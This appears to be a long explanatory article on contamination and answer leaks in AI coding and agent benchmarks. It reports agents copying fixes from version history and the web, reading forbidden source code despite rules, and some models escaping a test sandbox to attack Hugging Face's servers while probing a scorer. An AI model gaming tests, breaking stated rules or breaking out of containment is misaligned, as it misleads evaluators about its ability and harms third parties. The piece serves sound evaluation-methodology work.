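The paper's headline results, in the top row, are that the model scored roughly six times as high on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, and three times as high as on SWE-rebench. These gaps depend heavily on requiring the model to find every edited file. When it found one edited file on SWE-bench Verified, it had usually found them all, as one would expect if most fixes change a single file, but on BeetleBox it usually missed some. When one correct file is enough, the gaps shrink to about 1.7 and 2.1 times.

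When given a list of file names, the model found at least one edited file slightly more often on the January 2025 issues than on SWE-bench Verified, but it found every edited file much less often. According to the paper, the model's training data end in November 2024, so it is unlikely to have seen the fixes for the January issues. Much of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified in finding at least one file when it saw only the issue text may therefore have come from remembering which files those projects contain. An agent in an ordinary run can get the same information by listing the folder.

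### Comparing code with the original

Liang and colleagues came closer to separating memory of a project from memory of a fix. They deleted the functions each reference solution changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences (tokens are words or pieces of code) that matched the repaired functions. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on the outside projects.

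A repaired function usually keeps most of its old code, so a model's output may match it because the model remembers the buggy version. The researchers therefore compared each output with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was a few points closer to the repaired version. On newer issues, most models' output was closer to the buggy version, which would fit their having seen only that version.

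In another test, models received the lines just before each change and continued the code. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model. However, a passage can be a single predictable line. The paper doesn't report this figure for other benchmarks.

Exact matching also misses remembered answers that a model has slightly reworded. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a security patch by OpenAI's Codex that puts the same check in the same place as the developer's patch but uses a different error message. However, two patches may also look alike because there is only one sensible fix.

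For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used another model to judge whether patches were remembered from training. That model compared each patch with the reference solution, looking for copied comments and for identical code that could have been written differently. It discounted overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench benchmarks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

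The original lead was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, so Anthropic has good grounds to conclude that memory was not the main cause of the improvement. But the auditor can miss a reworded patch, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder flagged tasks. A patch that resembles the reference solution doesn't prove that the model needed its memory, either. In one run, the model derived and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the reference solution.

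### EVMbench and tasks from after the cutoff

A model can't remember a fix written after its training cutoff, so evaluators can compare its scores on tasks from before and after that date without judging what counts as recall. The two sets of tasks have to be equally hard, though, and the dispute over EVMbench shows that this is difficult to arrange.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents have to find, repair or exploit known flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The flaws come from 40 security reviews. OpenAI counts 117 of them on its page, while later critics count 120.

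EVMbench turns off web access, so agents can't look the reviews up. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that the models had probably trained on them. Most of the reviews came from public contests in 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models had training cutoffs between May and August 2025. EVMbench includes a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can use to find its files and exclude them from training. The string doesn't help exclude copies of the reviews published elsewhere, and it has no effect on models that have already trained on them. OpenZeppelin's argument is based on dates and doesn't show that any model recalled a review.

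*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested whether memory had inflated the EVMbench scores, using 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model it evaluated. If memory had inflated the scores, detection should have been lower on the new incidents. But the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of 20 new flaws (65%), compared with 47.5% of those in EVMbench. On exploitation, the best score fell from 61.1% on EVMbench to zero on the new incidents, with no success in 110 attempts.

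Neither comparison isolates the effect of memorisation. Each new incident had one serious flaw that an attacker had already used, which may have made the flaw easier to spot. The exploitation task was harder than EVMbench's, because agents had to make a profit on a copy of the live blockchain without hints. Peng and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence of memorisation. EVMbench is probably contaminated, but nobody has established how much this raised the scores.

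### When memory supplies a missing requirement

Contamination matters more when the tests require something the task never states. Django can generate a web form for editing many database records at once. In the SWE-bench Verified task `django__django-14725`, the model must provide a way to stop users from adding new records through this form. Django's maintainers added an option called `edit_only`, and the hidden tests require that name although the task text does not mention it.

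GPT-5.2 solved the task. Its reasoning included an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", the possibility that the code it was given was older, and a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces the model's knowledge of the parameter to Django's release notes. Removing every SWE-bench file from the training data would therefore not have removed the answer, which was also in ordinary documentation that is useful for training a coding model.

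A hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks shows how remembered answers affect scores. Eighty of the tasks are unfair because they require a name that nobody could guess. Two equally skilled agents each write working code for 80% of the unfair tasks and 80% of the other 420. The agent with no memory of the projects passes 336 of the 420 and none of the unfair tasks, for a score of 67.2%. The other agent remembers the required name in half of the unfair tasks, so it passes 32 more tasks and scores 73.6%.

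The agent with the memory leads by 6.4 points, though it is no better at programming. Its score is also closer to the true solve rate of 80%, because its memory prevented false rejections. Its extra patches work, so checking them would find nothing wrong. The comparison between the agents is still misleading, partly because the tests are hidden. If both agents could read the tests, both would know the name.

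Memorization may affect a large share of the remaining gains on SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which implies that the model passed at least 59 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged flawed. The score can't show how many of those passes came from memory.

A mistaken answer key can also reward a model for having seen the answers in training. OpenZeppelin considers at least four of the flaws listed in EVMbench impossible to exploit. These came from reviews after August 2025, which the models had probably not seen. If an older review contains a similar mistake, a model that remembers it gets credit, while a model that analyses the contract correctly loses a point.

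### Private, recent and altered tasks

The surest defence is to use code that its owner has never published. *Harness or Model?* (2026) takes 179 tasks from four private production codebases. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, which uses coding sessions from the company's own engineers. The protection lasts as long as the code and tasks stay secret. A secret list of tasks from public projects gives weaker protection, because the fixes are public. Testing another company's model usually means sending the tasks to that company's servers, so secrecy depends on what the company does with them.

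Private tasks are hard to trust because outsiders can't inspect them. Later audits found many bad tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, even though both had already passed through human review. A private set may have as many, but only its owner can check. *Harness or Model?* releases its method and code, so others can build a similar set but can't check its private tasks. Cursor also develops the models that it grades on CursorBench. An independent auditor with confidential access to the tasks could reduce the problem.

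Anyone can inspect recent public tasks, but the tasks rule out remembered answers only for models trained before they appeared. SWE-rebench keeps collecting new issues for this reason. *TensorBench* (2026) points out that later training data can include records of agents' runs and their successful patches as well as the tasks. Because new models arrive every few months, a task set may stay out of training data for only one generation of models, which leaves reviewers equally little time to find and fix its defects.

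Rewriting a task's description doesn't make the task new if its solution is already public. Experts rewrote the task descriptions in *SWE Atlas* (2026), but the reference code for its refactoring tasks is still in public version histories. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts write the tasks themselves, for codebases they know.

For some subjects, a program can generate new tasks. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) creates fresh cases in electrical engineering from a secret random seed. Outsiders can check the public cases and the scoring rules, and the evaluator can switch to a new seed if the old cases leak. All three agents tested did at least as well on fresh cases as on public ones, which gave no sign of contamination. This approach works only where a program can calculate how good an answer is, which is rarely possible for an arbitrary bug report.

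An evaluator can also alter known tasks. Anthropic did this with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, after finding most of its question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Researchers changed 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Unless the altered items were easier, exposure to the originals had added little to the scores. Anthropic could not make enough equivalent questions for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, so it left out those results.

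Chen, Yang and colleagues altered the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing the programs' behaviour. They reworded issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug. Together these changes lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. When three models were tested on individual changes, renaming lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The models therefore seem to have relied more on familiar names in the code than on the wording of the issue.

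The altered names may also be less helpful to any reader. For example, `QuerySet` can become `LedgerSuite`, a name unrelated to queries. To test this, the researchers made the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score stayed at 17.3%. But that is only 19 solved tasks, and a loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

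Outsiders can check these alterations by rerunning the original tests, as long as the evaluator publishes the method. People still have to judge whether the new version is equally hard, and here reviewers inspected 100 tasks for each type of change. A new random seed produces new names for every evaluation, so a model can't learn one disguised version in advance. However, the logic of the fix stays the same, so a model that recognises the problem can still use what it remembers. On one altered Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch.

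## Answers the agent can find while it works

Renaming a project's functions, or choosing bugs newer than the model, achieves little if the agent can look up the fix during the run. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, calls this kind of leak *solution contamination*. An agent working on an old bug can often copy a fix that didn't exist when the maintainer had to repair it.

Most of the routes are ordinary parts of a programmer's working environment:

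- *Version history.* Unless the harness deletes the later *commits* (saved sets of changes), the agent can search them for the fix.
- *Package registries and caches.* A registry distributes finished releases of a library, including those made after the fix. CAISI found that o3 sometimes installed the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the code. Copies of earlier downloads may also remain on the machine.
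- *Copies of the source.* A public project's code is on GitHub, and often on other code-hosting sites and in web archives too.
- *Published answers.* Some websites reproduce benchmark files, and competitors post walkthroughs of security puzzles. In CAISI's logs for Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles, GPT-5 found an answer online in three successful runs and o3 in one.
- *Leftover files.* CAISI's staff also discovered that a Cybench configuration file contained a solution, and that agents had found it.

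### Leftover version history

SWE-bench had a leak of the first kind until its developers patched it in October 2025. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) reports that in the 20 most recent submissions, fewer than 1% of the 500 solutions per submission had exploited the leak, so it changed a typical score by less than one point. CAISI found similarly little in its own logs. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later commits, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on, and o3 solved two of 498 tasks by reading newer code online. CAISI presents such counts as lower bounds because it searched the logs with an AI tool that may have missed cases.

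The effect was much larger at Poolside, which develops coding models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose over a weekend by "20%", apparently meaning percentage points, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The agent had been searching the leftover history for commits related to its task and reading the fix.

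The 20 points are not a controlled measurement of the leak, because a weekend of training may also have improved the model. But reinforcement learning rewards results, so if the training tasks have the same leak, a model that finds an answer this way is rewarded and becomes more likely to do it again. Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in two other benchmarks.

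The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a similar gap of 21.48 points between another model's (GLM-5.2) scores with and without protection against such exploits. It adds that copying a patch takes far fewer tokens than writing one, so a benchmark that leaks solutions also makes a model look cheaper to run than it is.

According to VentureBeat, an audit by Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, found Claude models reading fixes in SWE-bench Pro's bundled history. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, replaced its set of SWE-bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports the same replacement in the company's general intelligence index. The version notes in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* give no reason, so the leak is a plausible but unconfirmed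 cause. The removal came before OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro in July. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode.

### Cursor's rerun with the routes closed

Deleting the later commits does not stop an agent from finding the fix on the web. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the version history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

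Sometimes the environment contained a clue that a fix already existed. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix.

Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness that replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

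| Benchmark | Model (effort setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
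| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. It had the same tasks and the same open routes to the answers as Opus 4.8, so an open route inflates a score only if the model uses it, and the newer Claude models did so much more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. The loss may be larger at high effort because an agent that works longer has more chances to search.

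These differences change comparisons between models. With both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped from ninth to last among the 18 model settings that Jain lists.

The share of copied fixes is a poor estimate of how much leaks inflate a score. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks and copied the fix in about 400 of them. In the rerun, with the routes closed, it passed only about 103 fewer. It could apparently have passed roughly three quarters of those 400 tasks without copying the fix, by solving them or remembering the answer.

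The 14-point loss is a better estimate, but it could be too high or too low. The strict harness also blocked manuals and discussions that an honest agent might use, which would make the estimate too high. It left package registries open, and these may carry later releases with the fix, which would make the estimate too low. Jain also notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. The benchmark copies that Cursor used predated SWE-bench's fix for the history leak.

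Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because Jain presents the company's private CursorBench as a way to avoid the problem. But Cursor had little reason to exaggerate the losses of its own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro.

### ProgramBench with the internet on

In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The original source for many of the programs is easy to find online. Yang and colleagues normally run the benchmark without internet access. To test the effect of access, they gave four models unrestricted use of the internet but forbade them to look up the source.

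Nine AI judges (three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then read the record of each run. They checked whether the agent had obtained the source code or submitted a thin wrapper that just runs the original program. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, while others installed it through a package manager or read source files that a package manager had stored on the machine.

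The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models, most often for Opus 4.6, whose methods were subtler. Across all 786 judged runs, Yang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, which counts as moderate agreement. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Two of the disputes show why. On `handlr`, a task involving a Rust program, Sonnet 4.6 opened the package cache and read the source of several libraries that `handlr` depends on, but not the source of `handlr` itself. Five judges considered this a violation and four considered it legitimate. On another task, `codesnap`, the same model read the project's public API documentation, which explains how other programs can call its code. Four judges saw a violation and five did not, so the run went unflagged.

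One changed vote would have reversed either verdict. In both cases the judges knew what the agent had done but disagreed about whether the rules allowed it. More or better judges would not necessarily settle that disagreement. The 20% to 36% range depends on how a majority of judges interpreted the rule, although directly copying the project's repository violates it under any interpretation.

Yang and colleagues had tried writing more exact rules. When they prohibited particular behaviour, the more capable models found other ways to get the code, such as downloading it as a dependency instead of from GitHub. Models were also sometimes unsure what the rules allowed. While rebuilding the video tool FFmpeg, Sonnet 4.6 hesitated over whether it could download a library whose code is in FFmpeg's repository. The team decided that blocking the network was simpler and more rigorous than enforcing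 rules on its use.

Even with the connection cut, an agent could find the answer on its own machine. At first the team built each program inside the agent's environment and had a model delete the source afterwards. The model often missed caches and build files, which agents later found. The team now builds the program in a separate environment, copies over only the finished executable, and starts a new version history.

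Opus 4.6's 21% on ProgramBench can be consistent with its loss of less than a point in Cursor's rerun. The 21% measures forbidden lookups, whether or not they raised the score. An agent that has to rebuild an entire program also has more to gain from the source code than one repairing a single bug.

### When searching is the task

Evaluators can't cut off an agent's internet access if they want to measure how well it searches the web. BrowseComp, for example, is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent is supposed to piece each answer together from ordinary pages, but it may find a page that contains both the question and the answer.

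Anthropic found some of these cases with an improved detection system and corrected its published scores. The system flagged 11 answers by Claude Opus 4.6 in the multi-agent configuration. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

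For the single-agent scores, Anthropic used a cruder method, marking the additional flagged answers wrong without a rerun. This lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 0.71. In the reruns, the models answered 13 of the 22 flagged questions correctly, so marking all flagged answers wrong probably underestimates what the models can do. As with the fixes that Opus 4.8 copied, an agent that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it.

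Other benchmarks have also leaked through search. *Search-Time Data Contamination* examines agents that search the web while answering knowledge questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark's dataset, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site. A leak that affects 3% of questions can add at most three percentage points to a score, which is small compared with the losses in Cursor's rerun but enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

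A leak can also be partial. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an agent may retrieve information about the benchmark, or the context of a question, without seeing the answer. This information can still narrow the search, and a detector that looks only for the answer itself will miss it.

Blocking pages known to contain copies of a benchmark works only until someone posts another copy. An evaluator can instead have the agent search a fixed collection of checked documents. This keeps benchmark copies out and gives every model the same material, but it no longer tests how the agent copes with the live web, which is part of the skill many of these benchmarks are meant to measure.

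### Agents that left the test environment

Agents can also break through network restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, where they were supposed to be able only to install packages, and attacked Hugging Face's servers. The models were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws, with some safeguards switched off.

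OpenAI first reported that the models were looking for the test solutions. METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Within hours they could produce answers that would have passed. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and many went on to look for a way around that imagined check. About 1,200 agents became involved in the wider effort, and about 700 joined the attack.

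Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and nobody ran a comparison in which every task was solvable. Still, their findings are consistent with the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, in which GPT-5 passed far fewer impossible tasks once it could stop and call for a human. An impossible task can do more damage than lowering a score, especially if the agent is persistent and has no accepted way to give up.

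### What isolation costs

Programmers normally use version history, packages and the web, so an agent without them works under unusual conditions. Evaluators differ in how much they remove. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs that block network access but delete only the history after each issue. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes restricting the network less and the history more.

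| Evaluator | Version history the agent sees | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Everything up to the issue | None |
| CAIS | A single commit | Open, except for GitHub |
| Jain (Cursor) | A single commit | Approved package registries only |
| Yang and colleagues | A single commit | None |

Of these, Epoch AI's treatment of commit history comes closest to what a maintainer had at the time. The agent can still find out when and why someone wrote a piece of code, but it can't read the fix. Reducing the history to a single commit removes that legitimate information too. Doing so makes more sense in ProgramBench, where older commits would identify the project and contain its source.

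It is harder to block answers on the network without also blocking legitimate help. Blocking GitHub leaves registries, archives and other hosts open, and CAIS warns that its protections may be incomplete. The same block can also restrict too much. When Adams and colleagues tried it, their own harness needed GitHub to install software, and they didn't want to discourage agents from reading the code of libraries that a project uses.

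Some tasks are impossible offline. One task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, requires the agent to download a video from YouTube and extract the moves of a computer game from it. Adams and colleagues point to a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the moves instead. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to reconstruct a program that draws images by tracing rays of light. It found a similar but not identical program, which had inspired the one in the task, on a programmer's website. Recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is a valuable engineering skill, and Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating outright.

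Isolation also limits which tasks an evaluator can include. Yang and colleagues had to leave out programs such as a Wikipedia reader and a chess client that finds opponents online. They kept 18 networking tools, which agents can test against servers on their own machine. Since agents can't download sample images, audio or spreadsheets, the team supplies these files where the tests use them.

Evaluators can instead leave the network on and examine what the agent does with it. Artificial Analysis now does this for FrontierCode. A scanner gives zero to any attempt that fetched the original fix, and sends less clear cases, such as a visit to a copy of the repository, to an AI judge. For Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis tells the judge to "judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." The agent may install packages and read library documentation. An unsuccessful search for the answer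 is also allowed if the agent then solves the task itself.

A rule like this would settle some of the disputes in ProgramBench because it establishes in advance that documentation is acceptable, but a judge still has to notice violations. An agent that copied a fix it could have written also gets zero, so the score measures both ability and compliance. Rerunning flagged tasks without the leak, as Anthropic did for part of BrowseComp, gives a better estimate of ability, but it requires extra runs and works only if the evaluator can find and block the leak.

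Instructions not to cheat help a little. When Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt prohibiting online solutions and copying from the project's history, their model cheated less often but did not stop. The sentence also let the evaluators penalise a lookup without wondering whether the agent had known it was forbidden.

Evaluators could also restrict information by date. The agent would get only the version history, packages and documentation that existed when the user reported the bug. That would preserve most of what a maintainer used while excluding the fix. It is more work than disconnecting the machine from the network, since someone has to assemble the old packages and pages for every task, and it can't remove what the model learned in training. It would also be the wrong restriction for testing how an agent handles a bug that others have already fixed, because a sensible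 programmer would look up the fix and use it.

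## Documentation, source code and tools as part of the task

Cutting an agent off from the web blocks access to manuals as well as leaked answers. A manual rarely contains the answer to a task, but removing it changes what the task tests. With the documentation, an agent has to find the right passage and apply it, whereas without it the agent has to remember how the software works, infer it from other evidence, or find out by experiment.

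Suppose an agent has to use an unfamiliar library to write a program that prints the local time of the next high tide at a harbour. The library's function `next_high(harbour, start)` expects `start` in universal time and returns the number of minutes from `start` until high tide. Neither fact is clear from the function's name.

- *With the manual*, the agent has to find the page for `next_high`, notice both facts and convert the times. This tests searching and careful reading.
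- *With only the source code*, it has to follow the calculation and work out the units from the arithmetic. This tests how well it understands other people's code.
- *With neither, but with a copy that it can run and not read*, it can experiment. If it moves `start` forward by an hour and the result falls by 60, the function is probably counting minutes from `start`. To discover the time zone, it needs a tide whose time it already knows.
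- *With neither, and no way to run the library*, it can only remember or guess. If the library is newer than the model, success is mostly luck.

The finished program could be identical in all four cases, but an evaluator would learn something different about the agent from each.

### Documentation for functions that have changed

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how documentation affects models' use of 270 functions from popular Python libraries. After the models' training cutoffs, the libraries had replaced 45 of these functions, modified 128 and added 97. For each function, the models had to write a short program that used it. In one condition, the prompt contained only a brief note about the change; in the other, it also contained the official documentation, with the function's parameters, return type and examples.

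On average, the 11 models made some use of the new interface in 74.64% of programs with the note alone and 92.87% with the documentation. Among the programs that used it, the share that ran without an error rose from 42.55% to 66.36%. The last two percentages have different denominators, because more programs used the interface with the documentation. According to the published counts, GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, wrote a program that used the interface and ran without an error in 153 of 270 attempts (57%) with the note alone and 195 of 270 (72%) with the documentation.

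More material did not always help. On modified functions, GPT-4o mini wrote 94 working programs out of 128 with the note alone and 87 with the documentation, a difference that may be due to chance. CodeLlama-13B fell from 44 to 17, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. A modification often affects a single parameter, so the note may already contain most of what a model needs, and a full page of documentation gives it more to misread. When Ashik and colleagues asked CodeLlama-13B to reason about the documentation and then check its program, it wrote 77 working programs, so the documentation was usable but the model had used it badly before.

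These results are old, since all 11 models have knowledge cutoffs in 2023 or earlier. The models also answered a prompt without running their code. A current agent could run its program, read the error and try again, so it might need the documentation less. The researchers put the right page in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can find that page itself. A program that runs can still do the wrong thing, so even the higher rate may overstate how many programs were correct.

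### Hiding the surrounding code

In an October 2026 experiment with newer models, Qi, Liu and colleagues varied agents' access to source code (*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*). The agents wrote tests instead of programs. Each received a requirement in plain language, the declarations of most of the functions the requirement concerned, and a copy of the project with some of the code removed. The *target-hidden* version removed only the production code that carries out the required behaviour. The *all-hidden* version removed the bodies of all the project's production functions, leaving only their declarations. Both versions kept shared test data and setup files but removed the developers' tests for individual requirements.

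The evaluator ran each finished test on the complete program and scored it in two ways. The *pass rate* is the share of tests that run and succeed. This is a weak measure because a test that checks nothing also succeeds. The stricter measure uses *mutants*, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate error each. A test that fails on a mutant has detected the error and is said to *kill* the mutant. A generated test is *kill-complete* if it passes on the correct program and kills every mutant that the developers' own test kills.

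For example, a mutant of the earlier leap-year function might omit the rule for years divisible by 100. A test that tries only 2023 and 2024 passes on both the correct function and the mutant, so it misses the error. A test that also tries 1900 fails on the mutant and catches the error.

The table gives the results for the five configurations with high reasoning effort, in percent.

| Agent and model | Passed, target hidden | Passed, all hidden | Kill-complete, target hidden | Kill-complete, all hidden |
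|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8 | 75.4 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5 | 73.7 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5 | 65.3 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2 | 57.1 | 28.3 | 27.8 |

Hiding the surrounding code lowered the pass rate by 2.5 to 9.1 points and the kill-complete rate by 0.1 to 3.7 points. For three of the five configurations, the drop in the kill-complete rate was too small to distinguish from no change.

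The kill-complete rate fell less than the pass rate partly because fewer than half of the passing tests were kill-complete. If the lost passes had been typical, Codex with DeepSeek would have lost about 3 points of kill-completeness along with its 7.4 points of passes, but it lost only 0.1. Codex with GPT-6 Luna would have lost about 4 points of kill-completeness, but it lost 0.5. In these two cases, the lost passes seem to have come mainly from tests that would not have been kill-complete anyway.

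Qi and colleagues explain why the surrounding code helps agents write passing tests more than kill-complete ones. The code shows how to call the project's functions without causing an error, for instance that a certain class rejects a certain operation. Mistakes in such calls accounted for 13% of the failed attempts by Codex with DeepSeek when only the target was hidden, and 34% when all the code was. For Codex with Luna, the share rose from 32% to 51%. A thorough test also needs the right starting state and the right checks, which production code seldom specifies. Among passing tests that were not kill-complete, 90% to 99% fell short where the requirement left the starting state or the checks unclear.

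Reference material helps agents only if they get far enough to use it. Aider, another coding agent, passed 9.7% in both versions when running DeepSeek without reasoning. In more than half of its attempts, it delivered no test.

Removing source code can separate models that otherwise perform similarly. SRE-Bench asks agents to work out the logic of a compiled program, which people can't easily read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports single-attempt scores of 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that provides source code, the same three models scored 74.1%, 72.7% and 73.7%. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and a developer may have trained its model to avoid some security work, so the contrast doesn't measure the effect of hiding the source. It does suggest that performance on tasks with source code is a poor predictor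 of performance on tasks without it.

### Tools and their descriptions

Each tool an agent can call comes with a short description of what it does, what inputs it takes and what it returns. The agent usually has to choose a tool from these descriptions alone. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out that when two tools do the same thing, the agent chooses between them mainly by their descriptions. According to *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), vague or overlapping descriptions can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, skip one it needs, claim to have used one it didn't, or misread the result.

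Shortening a tool's description therefore changes the task much as removing a manual does. Suppose a calendar tool takes a `time` argument, and the complete description gives the time zone. If a shortened description omits the zone, the agent has to infer it from other calendar entries. If there is no description, the agent may have to call the tool to see what happens, which is harmless if the tool only reads a calendar but risky if it sends invitations.

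Real tools often have incomplete descriptions. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tested how agents cope with missing details such as parameter types, and found that many descriptions in its tool collection already lacked them. To get a complete set for comparison, the researchers filled in some by hand and had GPT-4o write the rest, partly from the results of calling the tools. So even in an ordinary evaluation on such a collection, agents work without some information, though nobody chose to withhold it.

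An evaluator can also withhold tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave additional tools to agents that operate a computer through its screen, for the same tasks. Most models became more accurate and took fewer steps, but the size of the effect varied. A ranking with the tools therefore partly reflects how well models use them, and the order could change without the tools.

### Benchmarks with several levels of information

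An evaluator can run the same tasks under several information conditions and report a score for each. Security benchmarks do this most often, because attackers and defenders know different amounts about a flaw at different times.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past flaws from open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that makes the faulty version of a program crash but not the repaired version. There are four levels, each of which includes everything from the level before:

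- Level 0 gives the source code of the faulty version.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a crash report showing where the program failed.
- Level 3 adds the fix and the repaired source code.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues found much higher success rates again at levels 2 and 3. These scores are now out of date. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reported a level 1 score of 85.3% for the open model GLM-5.3. When agents approach the maximum score at one level, an evaluator can make the benchmark harder by moving to a lower level, without writing new tasks.

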